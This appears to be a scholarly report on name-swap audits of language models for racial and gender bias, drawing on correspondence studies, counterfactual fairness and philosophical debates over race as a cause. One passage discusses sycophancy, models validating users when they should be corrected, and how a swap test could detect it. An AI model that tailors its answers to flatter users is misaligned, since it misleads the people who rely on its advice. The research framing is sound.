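# Attribute-Swap Tests of Language Models and What Their Consistency Shows

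## What an attribute-swap test is and what people conclude from it

An attribute-swap test checks whether a language model answers differently depending on the race, gender or other social group of a person in the prompt. The tester writes two prompts that are identical except for one sign of the person's identity, sends both to the model and compares the answers. Researchers have run such tests on hiring, lending, medical triage and everyday advice. They treat the results as evidence about a model's fairness, and sometimes about its values or its tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

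A user asks a language model for salary advice: "My name is Greg Baker. I have eight years of experience and an interview next week for a marketing manager job in Chicago. What salary should I ask for?" A second prompt is the same except that the user's name is Jamal Jones. In the United States, Greg Baker is typically a White name and Jamal Jones a Black one. Suppose the model suggests $120,000 to Greg and $114,000 to Jamal (the figures are invented). It is hard to settle whether the test supports the obvious conclusion, that race made a difference of $6,000, and what that conclusion would even mean.

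In this report, the *category* is the social group that the swap is about, here race. The *cue* is the wording that conveys the category to the model, here a name, though it could also be a dialect or a plain statement.

### Whose identity changes

In the salary example, the identity belongs to the user. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) describes a very similar experiment. The prompt first states who the user is, then asks what starting salary to request for a specialist job in Denver. The model answers 30 times for each combination of identity, seniority and field. In the Stanford HAI interview *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, pointed out that a financial advice chatbot will most likely have the user's name already, so the user need not type it.

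The identity can also belong to a person the prompt describes. For example, a recruiter pastes in Jamal's résumé and asks for a rating, or a friend asks what Jamal should earn. In other tests, the tester assigns the identity to the model as a persona, with an instruction such as "Answer as a Black man in his forties who coaches job seekers."

Finding no difference in one of these set-ups is weak evidence about the others. If a model rates Jamal's résumé lower, the harm falls on someone who is not in the conversation and may never learn of it. If Jamal is the user and the model gives him worse advice, the harm falls on him, though there may be some reason for it to adapt to the person it is talking to. If the tester assigns the model a persona, the tester has practically asked for a difference, and the answers show how the model portrays a group.

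### The résumé experiment behind the method

The method is much older than language models. Social scientists call it a correspondence audit. They send employers or landlords matched written applications that differ in a cue such as the name, and count the replies. Most later work follows the experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan ran on newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004).

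The two economists took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced Boston job seekers' schools and past employers with Chicago ones, and vice versa. To choose new names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this second check because many people did not hear them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records. The economists sent four résumés to most ads, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black name.

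They sent 4,870 résumés, half under each kind of name. Résumés with White names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with Black names 6.45 percent, a ratio of 1.50, which is the source of the familiar "50 percent more callbacks." By their estimate, a White name increased callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with White names more, raising their callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent, compared with 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black names. Most employers treated the two groups equally, mainly because 83 percent of the ads produced no callbacks. Among employers who treated the groups differently, those who favored White applicants outnumbered those who favored Black applicants by more than two to one.

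Bertrand and Mullainathan say in a footnote that they refer to racial differences for ease of exposition, but that the effects "technically" concern how racial the names sound.

### Potential outcomes, intervention and confounding

The causal effect of a name on how an employer treats a résumé is the difference between two *potential outcomes*: what the employer would do if the name on the résumé were Greg, and what the same employer would do if it were Jamal. Researchers can't observe both outcomes because an employer sees a given résumé under only one name. Instead, they assign names at random and compare averages over groups of résumés.

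That comparison goes wrong when the groups differ in some other way that also affects the result, which is called *confounding*. Bertrand and Mullainathan explain that confounding is a serious problem in ordinary survey data on pay, because employers see things about applicants that surveys do not record. A pay gap between Black and White workers with the same recorded skills might reflect discrimination or some unrecorded difference. Assigning the names at random removes the problem. Random assignment is an *intervention*, meaning that someone sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, so its usual causes (here, the parents who pick a name) no longer determine it.

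Language models are easier to test in one respect, because the same model can receive both versions of a prompt, each in a fresh session, so the tester can see both outcomes. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a single pair of answers proves little, and the tester repeats each prompt many times and compares the two distributions. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) treats a chatbot as taking a name and a prompt and returning a random response, and it compares responses for names drawn from two sets, each typical of one group. Unrecorded traits of the applicant can hardly confound the comparison, because the model receives only the text. However, the tester has intervened on a string of letters, and philosophers dispute whether one can intervene on race at all.

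### Counterfactual fairness

The idea that a fair system gives the same answer in both versions has a formal statement, due to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Their subject was prediction systems for things like insurance and policing, and their condition, in slightly condensed notation, reads:

$$p_{a}(y) = p_{a'}(y), \quad \text{where } p_{v}(y) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow v}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

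In the formula, *A* is the protected attribute, such as race; *a* is this person's actual value, *a′* is another possible value, and *v* stands for either. *X* stands for everything else on record about the person, and *x* for the recorded values. *U* stands for unobserved background factors that nothing else in the model causes. *Ŷ* (read "Y-hat") is the system's prediction, and *y* is any particular value it can take. The arrow marks an intervention, so *A ← v* means "set the attribute to *v*". The vertical bar means "given".

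The left side is the probability that the system predicts *y* for this person as they are. The right side is the probability that it would have predicted *y* for the same person, with the same background factors, if the attribute had been different. Counterfactual fairness requires the two to be equal for every prediction *y* and every alternative *a′*.

Computing the right side requires a causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes. One first estimates the background factors *U* from the person's recorded data, then replaces the equation for *A* with the fixed value *a′*, and finally solves the remaining equations to find what else changes.

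That last step matters a lot, as Kusner and colleagues illustrate with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. People of a certain race also buy red cars more often, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car color therefore charges that group more, even though it never looks at race. Changing a driver's race in the causal model while holding aggressiveness fixed also changes the car's color and therefore the premium, so the pricing rule fails the test.

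An attribute swap tests something narrower than the formula describes. In the formula, changing race also changes the things that race influences, but the salary prompts hold those things fixed. Jamal keeps Greg's eight years of experience, although a Greg who had grown up Black might have had a different career by now.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, made the narrower version explicit. They worked on toxicity classifiers, programs that score how offensive a comment is. One such program gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. Their condition is

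$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

Here *f* is the classifier's score, Φ(*x*) is the set of texts made by exchanging identity words in *x*, and ε is the largest gap in scores the tester will tolerate. The test doesn't require a causal model of society, because only the identity word changes. Garg and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they change words in a text, not the identities of actual people. They also exempt pairs in which the swap changes the right answer.

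"The same answer" is harder to define when a chatbot replies in prose. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, say the two prompts should lead to similar distributions of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The wording may vary, so replies can greet Greg and Jamal by name without failing. The researchers concede that no general procedure extracts all this from free text, and for training they use a separate model's score of each reply's quality as a proxy.

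### Two early audits and what came after

Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, applied the correspondence audit to advice from language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Their 42 prompt templates covered buying a car or a bicycle, predicting chess matches and elections, judging athletes, and making a job offer. The name belonged to a person in the prompt, such as the seller of the bicycle. The advice was less favorable to people with names typical of racial minorities and of women, and least favorable to those with names typical of Black women. Nyarko told Stanford HAI in an interview that the model suggested offering about $150 for a bicycle when the seller had a White-sounding name and $75 when the seller had a Black-sounding name. For a car, the suggested offers were $18,000 and $16,000, respectively.

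There were exceptions in basketball, where the models rated Black players above White ones, and in chess, where they favored men over women but showed no racial gap. Including a number in the prompt could also remove the disparity. For example, when the user mentioned the car's book value, the models gave the same figure whatever the seller's name.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) found an effect in the opposite direction in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They had a model rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district from 1 to 5, using their résumés and interview transcripts. In the raw ratings, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants if a pass required a 5, but less often if a 4 was enough. We can't infer much about the model from either pattern, because the groups may have differed in their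 qualifications, which would confound the comparison.

The researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other details that indicate race or gender. Across eight models, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than White ones. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt. On GPT-3.5, the only model they tested this way, it also held when they told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines and when they replaced the Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

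Both teams tested GPT-4, so a difference between models cannot fully explain why their results differ. One task asked for a dollar figure based on almost no information, while the other asked for a rating based on a detailed file. More information might explain why a gap shrinks, but it is harder to see why it would reverse the gap. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the cause is the last phase of training, when developers tune a model toward desirable outputs, which may have effects that are hard to predict. They recommend a new audit for each application.

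Studies of newer models still disagree. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between names remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models rated Black-named applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a negligible difference. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six smaller models fill a blank with one of two first names and found a bias toward White names, though it was weaker than the biases on gender and age.

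In the audit closest to the salary example, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models for negotiation advice 80,000 times, using first names and pronouns to signal gender. All four set higher salary targets for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. Every name was typically White, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would treat Greg and Jamal differently.

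### Four conclusions

People draw four conclusions from results like these, and each one needs something that the comparison of answers does not supply.

One conclusion is that the category caused the difference, for example that Greg got the higher figure because he is White. Bertrand and Mullainathan randomized names, which can suggest social class as well as race. They checked whether callbacks were related to the education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relation. Gaebler and colleagues checked whether the models had picked up the intended race and gender, and in most cases the models identified them correctly more than 90 percent of the time. This shows that a model can infer race from the edited application, but not that race, rather than something else the name suggests, changed the rating.

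People also conclude from differing answers that the model is unfair. This rests on the moral premise that otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions, which is plausible for a salary and less so for some medical questions. The reverse inference, that a model is fair because its answers match, is shakier. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names before it rates anyone. It would pass every name swap but could still give people lower ratings because of other details in the file that reveal their group. In their own data, models could accurately infer race and gender from applications with the obvious signs removed. Garg and colleagues note that a classifier can also treat every swapped pair identically while being correct only on the kinds of text in which one of the groups actually appears.

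Some researchers connect unequal answers with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating users when they should be corrected or resisted. A swap that tests for this has to change an attribute of the user. Born and colleagues start from earlier findings that models affirm the views users express, and ask whether models also guess a user's goals from gender alone when the user has stated none. Demir and colleagues list sycophancy among the effects of relying too heavily on personal context. But unequal answers aren't always sycophantic. Advising Jamal to ask for less, for example, hardly flatters him. To show sycophancy, a tester has to ask a question with an answer the user would rather not hear, and check whether the model gives that answer to some users but not others.

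The most ambitious conclusion is that the answers reveal the model's values. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate employment terms as typical of a breadwinner or a caregiver. The ratings correlated closely with the models' advice (0.71 in absolute value), which ranked stock options higher for men and parental leave higher for women. That advice could reflect a traditional view of the sexes or just patterns in the training text. Nyarko gives the second explanation for the car prices in the interview with Stanford HAI: if sellers with Black-sounding names get less for their cars in online listings, a model that has learned from those listings will suggest lower prices for them. A value should persist when the question changes slightly, but in the car-price audit, mentioning a book value was enough to eliminate the difference.

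## Stating what the swap is meant to change: race, the perception of race, or a signal of race

In the salary example, the tester replaces "Greg Baker" with "Jamal Jones", hoping to learn something about race. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what changing the name has to do with race, partly because some of them deny that race can be a cause.

### Holland's objection and the replies

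Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, compares three explanations of a student's good exam result: she is a woman, she studied, or her teacher coached her. Holland counts something as a cause only if the *unit*, the person or thing that receives the treatment, could have received the alternative instead. Coaching clearly qualifies because the teacher could have withheld it, so the same student has two potential outcomes, one with coaching and one without. Holland treats studying as a borderline case because it is voluntary and an experimenter can't straightforwardly impose it. Being a woman doesn't qualify because it is an attribute, and a unit whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit". The student therefore has no second outcome to compare, and "she did well because she is a woman" can only mean that women did better than men on the exam.

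Holland says the same of race. On this view, "Greg got the higher figure because he is White" could only mean that White users get higher figures. Holland requires only that the experiment be possible in principle, even if cost or ethics would prevent anyone from running it.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that this standard excludes too much. Holland denies that a child's achievement in primary school can be a cause of the choice of secondary school, even though grades plainly help determine which schools admit the child. Marcellesi also doubts that an experiment on race is impossible in principle. If biological and social factors together determine a person's race, an experimenter could assign both at random by altering the genes of embryos and swapping the embryos between mothers. This would be monstrous, and nobody has the technology, but it would break no law of nature.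 (It would fail, as Marcellesi concedes, if a person's race depends on who their biological parents are.)

A more radical reply is that causes don't need to be manipulable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defends this view in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, list the philosopher Clark Glymour and the economist James Heckman on the same side. Pearl was answering two epidemiologists who called the effect of obesity on mortality undefined because diet and exercise might produce the same weight but different death rates. For Pearl, the effect of obesity is what would follow from a minimal, hypothetical intervention that changed obesity and left everything else in place, including the processes that respond to it. Nobody can change a tire's pressure without changing its volume, its temperature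 or the amount of gas in it, but people still talk sensibly about how tire pressure affects the ride.

Pearl's reply deals with changes that are impossible in practice, but someone must still say what the minimal change would be. Physicists can do that for pressure, which has a definition independent of the ways of changing it, but race has no comparable definition that everyone accepts.

### Too many ways to change race

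Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks the important question is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties, not whether someone would remain the same person after a change of race. In a drug trial, the untreated patients show what would have happened to the treated ones because the two groups differ, on average, only in the drug. If instead nobody could move from one group to another without changing in every other respect too, there would be no way to tell whether group membership causes an outcome or is only evidence of it.

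According to Weinberger, the trouble with race is often that too many interventions would count as changing it. One could change a person's appearance, how people see them in one setting, or whether they live in a society with racial disparities. These are different experiments and would have different results. For instance, someone turned down for a job last week is presumably not asking whether she would have got it if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, since that life might never have led her to apply.

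So the tester has to say which change the swap stands for, and then defend that change as relevant to discrimination.

### Changing what the decision maker perceives

One proposal is that the test changes the decision maker's perception of race. Greiner and Rubin (2011) developed this idea in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, illustrating it with studies of race in death penalty decisions. Even if a defendant's race is fixed, a juror could have perceived it differently.

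The proposal also specifies that the treatment begins when the decision maker first perceives the person's race. Researchers may hold fixed whatever came before that moment, but they should be careful with anything that came after, because it may be a result of the perception, and holding it fixed would then hide part of the effect.

James Greiner, a legal scholar, described two limits of the approach in blog posts. First, it needs a specific decision maker, such as a jury or a firm. In *Causation and Manipulation, V*, Greiner (2006) rejects "the set of all employers in the United States" as too diffuse, since nobody could say when the treatment happens. Second, it works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision maker for whatever happened earlier. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner notes that the law typically doesn't blame an employer for someone else's discrimination, even if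 it left some applicants with less education. But if a university spends less on women's sports because its female students show less interest, we may not want it to take that interest as given, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped it.

If the swap changes a perception, the salary test is a test of whether this model would have suggested a different figure if it had taken the user to be Black. A single model is specific enough to meet Greiner's first condition, but "language models in general" would not be. The second condition requires the tester to make a choice. By giving Jamal the same eight years of experience as Greg, the tester chooses not to hold the model responsible for any discrimination that affects how much experience Black applicants tend to have.

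The tester also needs evidence that the model took Jamal to be Black. Gaebler and colleagues looked for such evidence by having models identify the race of applicants. This evidence is incomplete, because a model that can name a user's race when asked may not have used that information when giving advice.

There are several objections to treating the perception of race as the cause. Marcellesi asks what causes the perception. If race itself can't be a cause, the perception must be caused by something correlated with race, such as skin color. An employer who acts on skin color will mistreat some people outside the racial group and spare some people in it, which looks more like color discrimination than race discrimination. Weinberger points out that readers of an audit don't need to know how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the name. Perception also can't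 simply replace race in a causal model, because race may have affected an applicant's qualifications through earlier discrimination that didn't involve the current employer's perception.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see a difficulty in defining what a perception of race includes. Studies have found that Black names lead people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher who tries to remove those beliefs from the measured effect assumes that they are not part of perceiving someone as Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption because they take race to be a social construction.

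### Changing one element of race

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into elements. Researchers may be unable to assign race as a whole, but they can study some of its elements separately, for example by exposing people to a racial cue. A name is one of these elements on this view, and the salary test measures whether the name changes the suggested salary.

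Treating the swap as a change of name avoids Holland's objection, since a person can change names and remain the same person. It also limits the conclusion to names. If the model gives Greg and Jamal the same figure, the tester can't assume that the figure would stay the same if another element of race changed.

Weinberger objects that the proposal doesn't explain how the sticks relate to the bundle, and so can't explain why experimenters choose the names they do. Replacing "Greg" with "Bartholomew" also changes a name, but it wouldn't test for racial discrimination. "Jamal" is a useful replacement because readers infer race from it. The name is therefore a proxy for race, which makes it distinct from race itself. A defender of the bundle could answer that only racially distinctive names count as sticks. But then what the name signals about race explains the choice, and calling the name a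 part of race adds little.

### Changing a signal of race

Weinberger proposes that an audit manipulates a signal of race to test the effect of race. The proposal uses three variables: a category *C*, a signal *S* and an outcome *Y*. In the salary example, *C* is the user's race, *S* is the name and *Y* is the salary the model suggests.

The tester first picks the two values of the category to compare, here White (*c*) and Black (*c′*). Next, the tester finds the signal that would ordinarily go with each value, such as "Greg Baker" and "Jamal Jones". The tester then sets the signal to one value and to the other, leaves the rest of the prompt alone, and compares the outcomes. In notation, the quantity of interest is

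$$Y(s(c')) - Y(s(c))$$

where *s(c)* is the signal a person would have if their category were *c*, and *Y(s)* is the outcome when the tester sets the signal to *s*. If race can affect the outcome only through the signal, this difference is the whole effect of race. If race also affects the outcome by another route, such as qualifications, the difference covers only the part that runs through the signal. Looking at that part alone involves a moral assumption, as Weinberger acknowledges: that an employer who takes the qualifications into account is not thereby discriminating.

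An ordinary intervention would not work here because it cuts a variable off from its usual causes. If employers knew that every applicant in the country had drawn a name at random, they would have no reason to infer anything from a name. The intervention would have removed the link between names and race, which is the reason for testing names.

In a signal manipulation, the experimenter also assigns the name, but chooses two names that differ as they would if the applicants' race differed. The assigned name does not depend on anyone's race. Employers still infer race from it because names and race are associated outside the experiment, and this association also makes the result relevant to real applicants.

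Weinberger compares this to the art market. A researcher who wants to know whether authenticity raises a painting's price can't turn a forgery into an original, but could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The label would be false, but it is the one a forgery would normally have. If galleries assigned such labels at random, buyers would learn to ignore them, and we would learn nothing from the experiment about the value of authenticity.

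This view differs from Greiner and Rubin's because it requires the signal to track the category. Weinberger describes an employer who rejects a White applicant after mistaking them for Black. If discrimination requires an accurate perception, this is not racial discrimination, and Weinberger admits that this conclusion may be controversial. On Greiner and Rubin's perception view, the mistake does not affect whether the rejection counts as racial discrimination.

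The two views also differ on which names a tester may use. To be a good signal of race, a name has to both track race and convey it. If a model associates a name with Black people but few Black people have it, the name could test the effect of perceived race but would be a poor signal of race. Maurice and Jerome, which Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped, tracked race but did not reliably convey it.

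With a signal manipulation, the salary test shows whether being Black, insofar as a name reveals it, changes the figure the model suggests. Weinberger describes an ideal signal as one that a person would have if and only if they belonged to the category, and names are far from ideal signals of race. A man called Jamal Jones is probably Black, but most Black men have other first names, and some men called Greg Baker are Black. The result therefore applies best to users whose names reveal their race.

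One objection to the account is that the list of signals that need changing may be endless. Weinberger discusses an example from Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), in which a man and a woman go to an interview in the same dress as a test for gender discrimination. The test fails because a dress means something different on a man than on a woman.

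After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics commissioned a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction might suggest that voters had not held Clinton's gender against her, though perhaps a fair test would also have changed the smiling and every other gesture that people read differently in men and women. As the test changes more of these gestures, it becomes less about how people would have treated Clinton as a man and more about how society treats male and female politicians.

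Weinberger accepts that causal claims about race or gender lose their clear meaning in such cases, but argues that they keep it for a résumé with one isolated name. The salary prompt is even simpler than a résumé.

A second problem, which remains even for simple prompts, is that the account cannot separate race from class, as Weinberger concedes. The model might have suggested $6,000 less to Jamal because it associated the name with a poorer family. Whether this counts as an effect of race depends on how the tester draws the line between race and class, which they must do before choosing the names.

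### When the decision maker is a model

Some of these difficulties are smaller in tests of models. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Scientists often get around this by assuming that the unit would respond the same way at another time and that the first trial leaves no lasting trace. Those assumptions are reasonable for a light switch but not for an employer, who may recognize Greg's résumé when it comes back under Jamal's name, or may already have filled the job.

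A model is much more like the light switch, provided that the tester keeps its version fixed and starts each session without stored memory.

The tester can also measure the effect separately for each prompt. A correspondence audit estimates an average over many employers, and Holland warns that an average can be a poor guide to any one unit when effects vary. If a model suggested $6,000 less to Jamal for marketing jobs and $6,000 more for nursing jobs, the average gap over equal numbers of the two would be zero, but repeated tests of each prompt would show both gaps.

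Testing a model also weakens Holland's objection about attributes, because the tester can treat the model as the unit instead of Greg. The tester then doesn't have to imagine Greg as someone else, and Greg need not be real. The treatment is a piece of text, and the model stays the same whichever text it receives. A researcher could also treat the employer as the unit in a résumé audit, but could hardly show one employer the same résumé under both names without giving the test away.

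None of this shows that an effect of the text is an effect of race. With enough repetitions, the tester could estimate the gap between Greg and Jamal to the nearest dollar and still not know whether the model was responding to race or class. The tester also learns little about real users unless their names track race and the model sees those names in practice.

Testers can sometimes avoid choosing a substitute name by blocking the signal of race instead. Weinberger discusses a study by Grogger and Ridgeway, who compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night. They assumed that officers can't see a driver's race before a stop at night, so a larger disparity by day would be evidence that officers took race into account. A tester who knew the races of a model's real users could do something similar by running their prompts with and without their names. If the racial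 gap in the answers shrank without the names, the names would have contributed to it.

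## Checking whether the category can be changed alone

Both salary prompts give eight years of experience and differ only in the name, so Greg and Jamal seem to differ only in race. Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, thinks that no experiment can achieve this, because people of different races always differ in other respects too. She still regards correspondence audits as valuable evidence of discrimination, but she disputes the usual explanation of why they are evidence.

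### The argument about identical candidates

She calls that explanation the counterfactual causal model of discrimination. Under this model, an employer discriminates against Jamal if he gets a worse result than an otherwise identical White man would have. The US National Research Council's report *Measuring Racial Discrimination* illustrates the idea with Dr. Seuss's Sneetches, creatures who get hot dogs and respect if they have a star stamped on them and contempt if they don't. Adding or removing the star changes nothing else about the Sneetch.

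Kohler-Hausmann thinks race is nothing like a stamp. She starts from social construction, the view that a category such as race exists through social practices and is not fixed by biology. On this view, slavery, immigration law, segregated housing and much else turned certain features of people's appearance into marks of rank. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The counterfactual model compares two candidates who are identical in everything except race.
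2. If race is a social construction, it shapes both what a person's other traits are and what people take those traits to mean.
3. So two candidates of different races are not otherwise identical, even if their files list the same traits.
4. The counterfactual model can treat them as identical only by reducing race to its outward signs, such as skin color or a name, without the social meaning of those signs.
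5. Outward signs without their social meaning are not race, as a social constructionist understands it. The counterfactual model therefore misdescribes both race and racial discrimination.

Greiner and Rubin propose treating the employer's perception of race, rather than race itself, as the treatment. On this view, that doesn't help, because the employer would have to see two candidates as the same except for race, and an employer who knows what race means in the United States can't do that.

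Suppose a tester wants the résumés of Jamal and Greg to show equal schooling and gives both a high school diploma. Employers may know that segregation and neglect left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, and may value Jamal's diploma less than Greg's. The tester could give Jamal a diploma from a well-known, mostly White school, but some employers might then suspect that affirmative action helped him. An integrated school would be an odd choice in a city that has hardly any. A test score has a similar problem, since such tests measure abilities that depend partly on where a child grew up. To defend any of these choices, the tester needs to know how race works and have a view about what employers may fairly consider.

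Kohler-Hausmann compares isolating the effect of race to isolating the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay. If a researcher controls for Germany's history, institutions, language and culture, no Germanness is left to have an effect.

A defender of audits could accept nearly all of this. If an employer values the same diploma less under Jamal's name, that is part of how the employer treats Jamal worse, and the callback rates will reflect it. The tester needs two files with the same words, but doesn't have to claim that employers attach the same meaning to them. So the argument is a weak objection to the experiment itself, but a stronger one to the phrase "the effect of race alone" and to explaining away part of a gap by saying the employer was only responding to the diploma.

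### Discrimination as a thick ethical concept

Kohler-Hausmann offers an alternative to defining discrimination as the effect of race on otherwise identical people. She borrows from the moral philosopher Bernard Williams, who called an ethical concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates. "Bad" is a thin concept, because someone who calls an act bad condemns it without describing it further. "Chivalry" and "piety" are thick, and people need to know a good deal about the society in question to apply them properly.

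She argues that discrimination is thick too. To call an act racially discriminatory is to describe it as drawing on or reproducing the social meaning of a race, and to condemn it for doing so. A police officer who arrests people because he hates freckles behaves badly and irrationally, but this is a different kind of wrong because freckles don't mark a rank in American society. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), an essay on her argument, makes a similar point about the choice of names in audits. If employers preferred Katies to Claires, that would be more puzzling than a preference for Gregs over Jamals, and arguably more irrational, but few people would think it the more serious injustice.

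The title of Kohler-Hausmann's paper refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and a shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free. Suppose the shopkeeper would have charged him without the makeup. Kohler-Hausmann grants that the makeup made the difference, but she denies that this fact identifies the act as discrimination. To see it as more than a shopkeeper's whim, we need to know what being White or Black means in the United States and have a moral view about how the shopkeeper should treat customers of each race.

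People can also agree about the counterfactual but disagree about the moral label. When Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, the group's expert calculated that a certain kind of Asian American applicant with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had more than a 36 percent chance if Harvard had treated him as White, more than 75 percent if he had been treated as Hispanic and more than 95 percent if he had been treated as African American. Someone who thinks a fair admissions policy may take race into account could accept every figure and still deny that Harvard had discriminated.

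In the salary test, a gap of $6,000 is therefore not yet a finding of discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann would say that the tester began judging before measuring the gap, by deciding that Greg and Jamal should have the same experience and the same job. This would be her answer to a critic who proposed measuring the gap first and judging it afterward. In her view, people find audits convincing because most of them already believe that candidates with those credentials deserve the same response whatever their race.

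### Royals and non-Royals

Kohler-Hausmann imagines an island whose people are either Royals or non-Royals. Royals wear purple capes, carry sticks, hold the best jobs and set the standards of taste. Non-Royals step off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. A visiting anthropologist might try to understand this by asking whether pedestrians would have stayed on the sidewalk if she had changed one person's cape and stick and nothing else.

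Kohler-Hausmann thinks the question would mislead the anthropologist. Islanders take anyone with the cape and stick to be a Royal, so changing these items changes much more than an outfit. If the anthropologist could change them without changing what anyone believed about the wearer, the island would have no Royals in the present sense, and nothing demeaning would happen on its sidewalks. To recognize the custom as demeaning, rather than as a sensible way of sharing a narrow path, she has to study the whole system of rank.

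Weinberger replies that putting a cape and stick on a non-Royal is a good test of whether islanders treat the two groups differently on sidewalks. The test wouldn't show why Royals have their privileges or whether the custom is wrong, so a lawmaker would need to know more before banning the custom. But anyone unsure whether the unequal treatment existed would have to run a test like this.

Kohler-Hausmann and Weinberger seem to have different experiments in mind. Kohler-Hausmann criticizes an experiment in which the cape changes and its social meaning plays no part in the result. Weinberger's experiment is a signal manipulation, which works only because the cape keeps its meaning and pedestrians take the wearer for a Royal. Real audits are like Weinberger's, since they rely on employers to draw conclusions from a name like Jamal. It's therefore hard to accept that an audit must reduce race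 to its outward signs, though researchers who describe their results carelessly may do so.

Weinberger adds that the law can hardly do without counterfactual tests. If an employer would also have rejected Jamal had he been White, that undermines his claim of racial discrimination. Employers are typically free to reject applicants they simply dislike, so a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish those rejections from rejections because of race. Weinberger concedes, however, that Kohler-Hausmann's objection succeeds in some disputes about sex discrimination, where the choice between two possible comparisons is itself moral.

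Little disagreement remains about the simplest audits. Kohler-Hausmann accepts them as evidence, and Weinberger accepts that no experiment can show which categories deserve protection. They still disagree about whether a tester can establish as a causal fact that "race made a difference to how the employer treated Jamal" before anyone decides whether the treatment was wrong.

### The modularity problem

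A more technical version of the objection concerns the diagrams researchers use to represent causes, in which arrows run from causes to effects. These diagrams must satisfy *modularity*, which requires that one can change a variable without thereby changing the others. For example, a switch turns on a lamp, but an electrician can cut the wire and then flip the switch while the lamp stays dark. Because the switch and the lamp are separate things, it makes sense to ask what the switch would do with the lamp held fixed.

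In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that social categories are separate from their supposed effects. Their example is sex. A researcher who draws a causal diagram of sex assumes that sex exists on its own, as a trait inside a person that causes social facts outside that person. The researcher also assumes that the links between sex and those facts could be changed without changing what sex means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject both assumptions. They think many things that researchers list as effects of sex are *constitutive* of it, meaning they are part of what it is to have a sex in our society.

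The same problem arises for race. Suppose Jamal's résumé includes a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. A researcher draws one arrow from race to the name, another from race to the university, and a third from race directly to the employer's decision. To measure the effect of the third arrow, the researcher changes Jamal's race to White but keeps the name and degree, which produces a White man named Jamal Jones who went to Howard.

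A non-Black man named Jamal who attended Howard could exist, but he is a strange choice for a comparison. If having such a name and attending such a school are part of what it is to be Black in the United States, then the researcher has tried to change Jamal's race while keeping some of what it consists of.

The comparison with a bill is too strict for individuals, though. Changing any item on a bill changes the total, but a Black man called Greg who went to a mostly White university is still Black. The constructionist claim about names and universities is more plausible for the category than for each of its members. If no names, schools, neighborhoods or risks were associated with being Black, the category would not exist in its present form, but changing one name in one prompt does not change the category. The modularity problem is therefore more serious for a diagram that represents race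 across a whole society than for the salary prompts, although it arises again whenever a prompt includes several facts associated with race.

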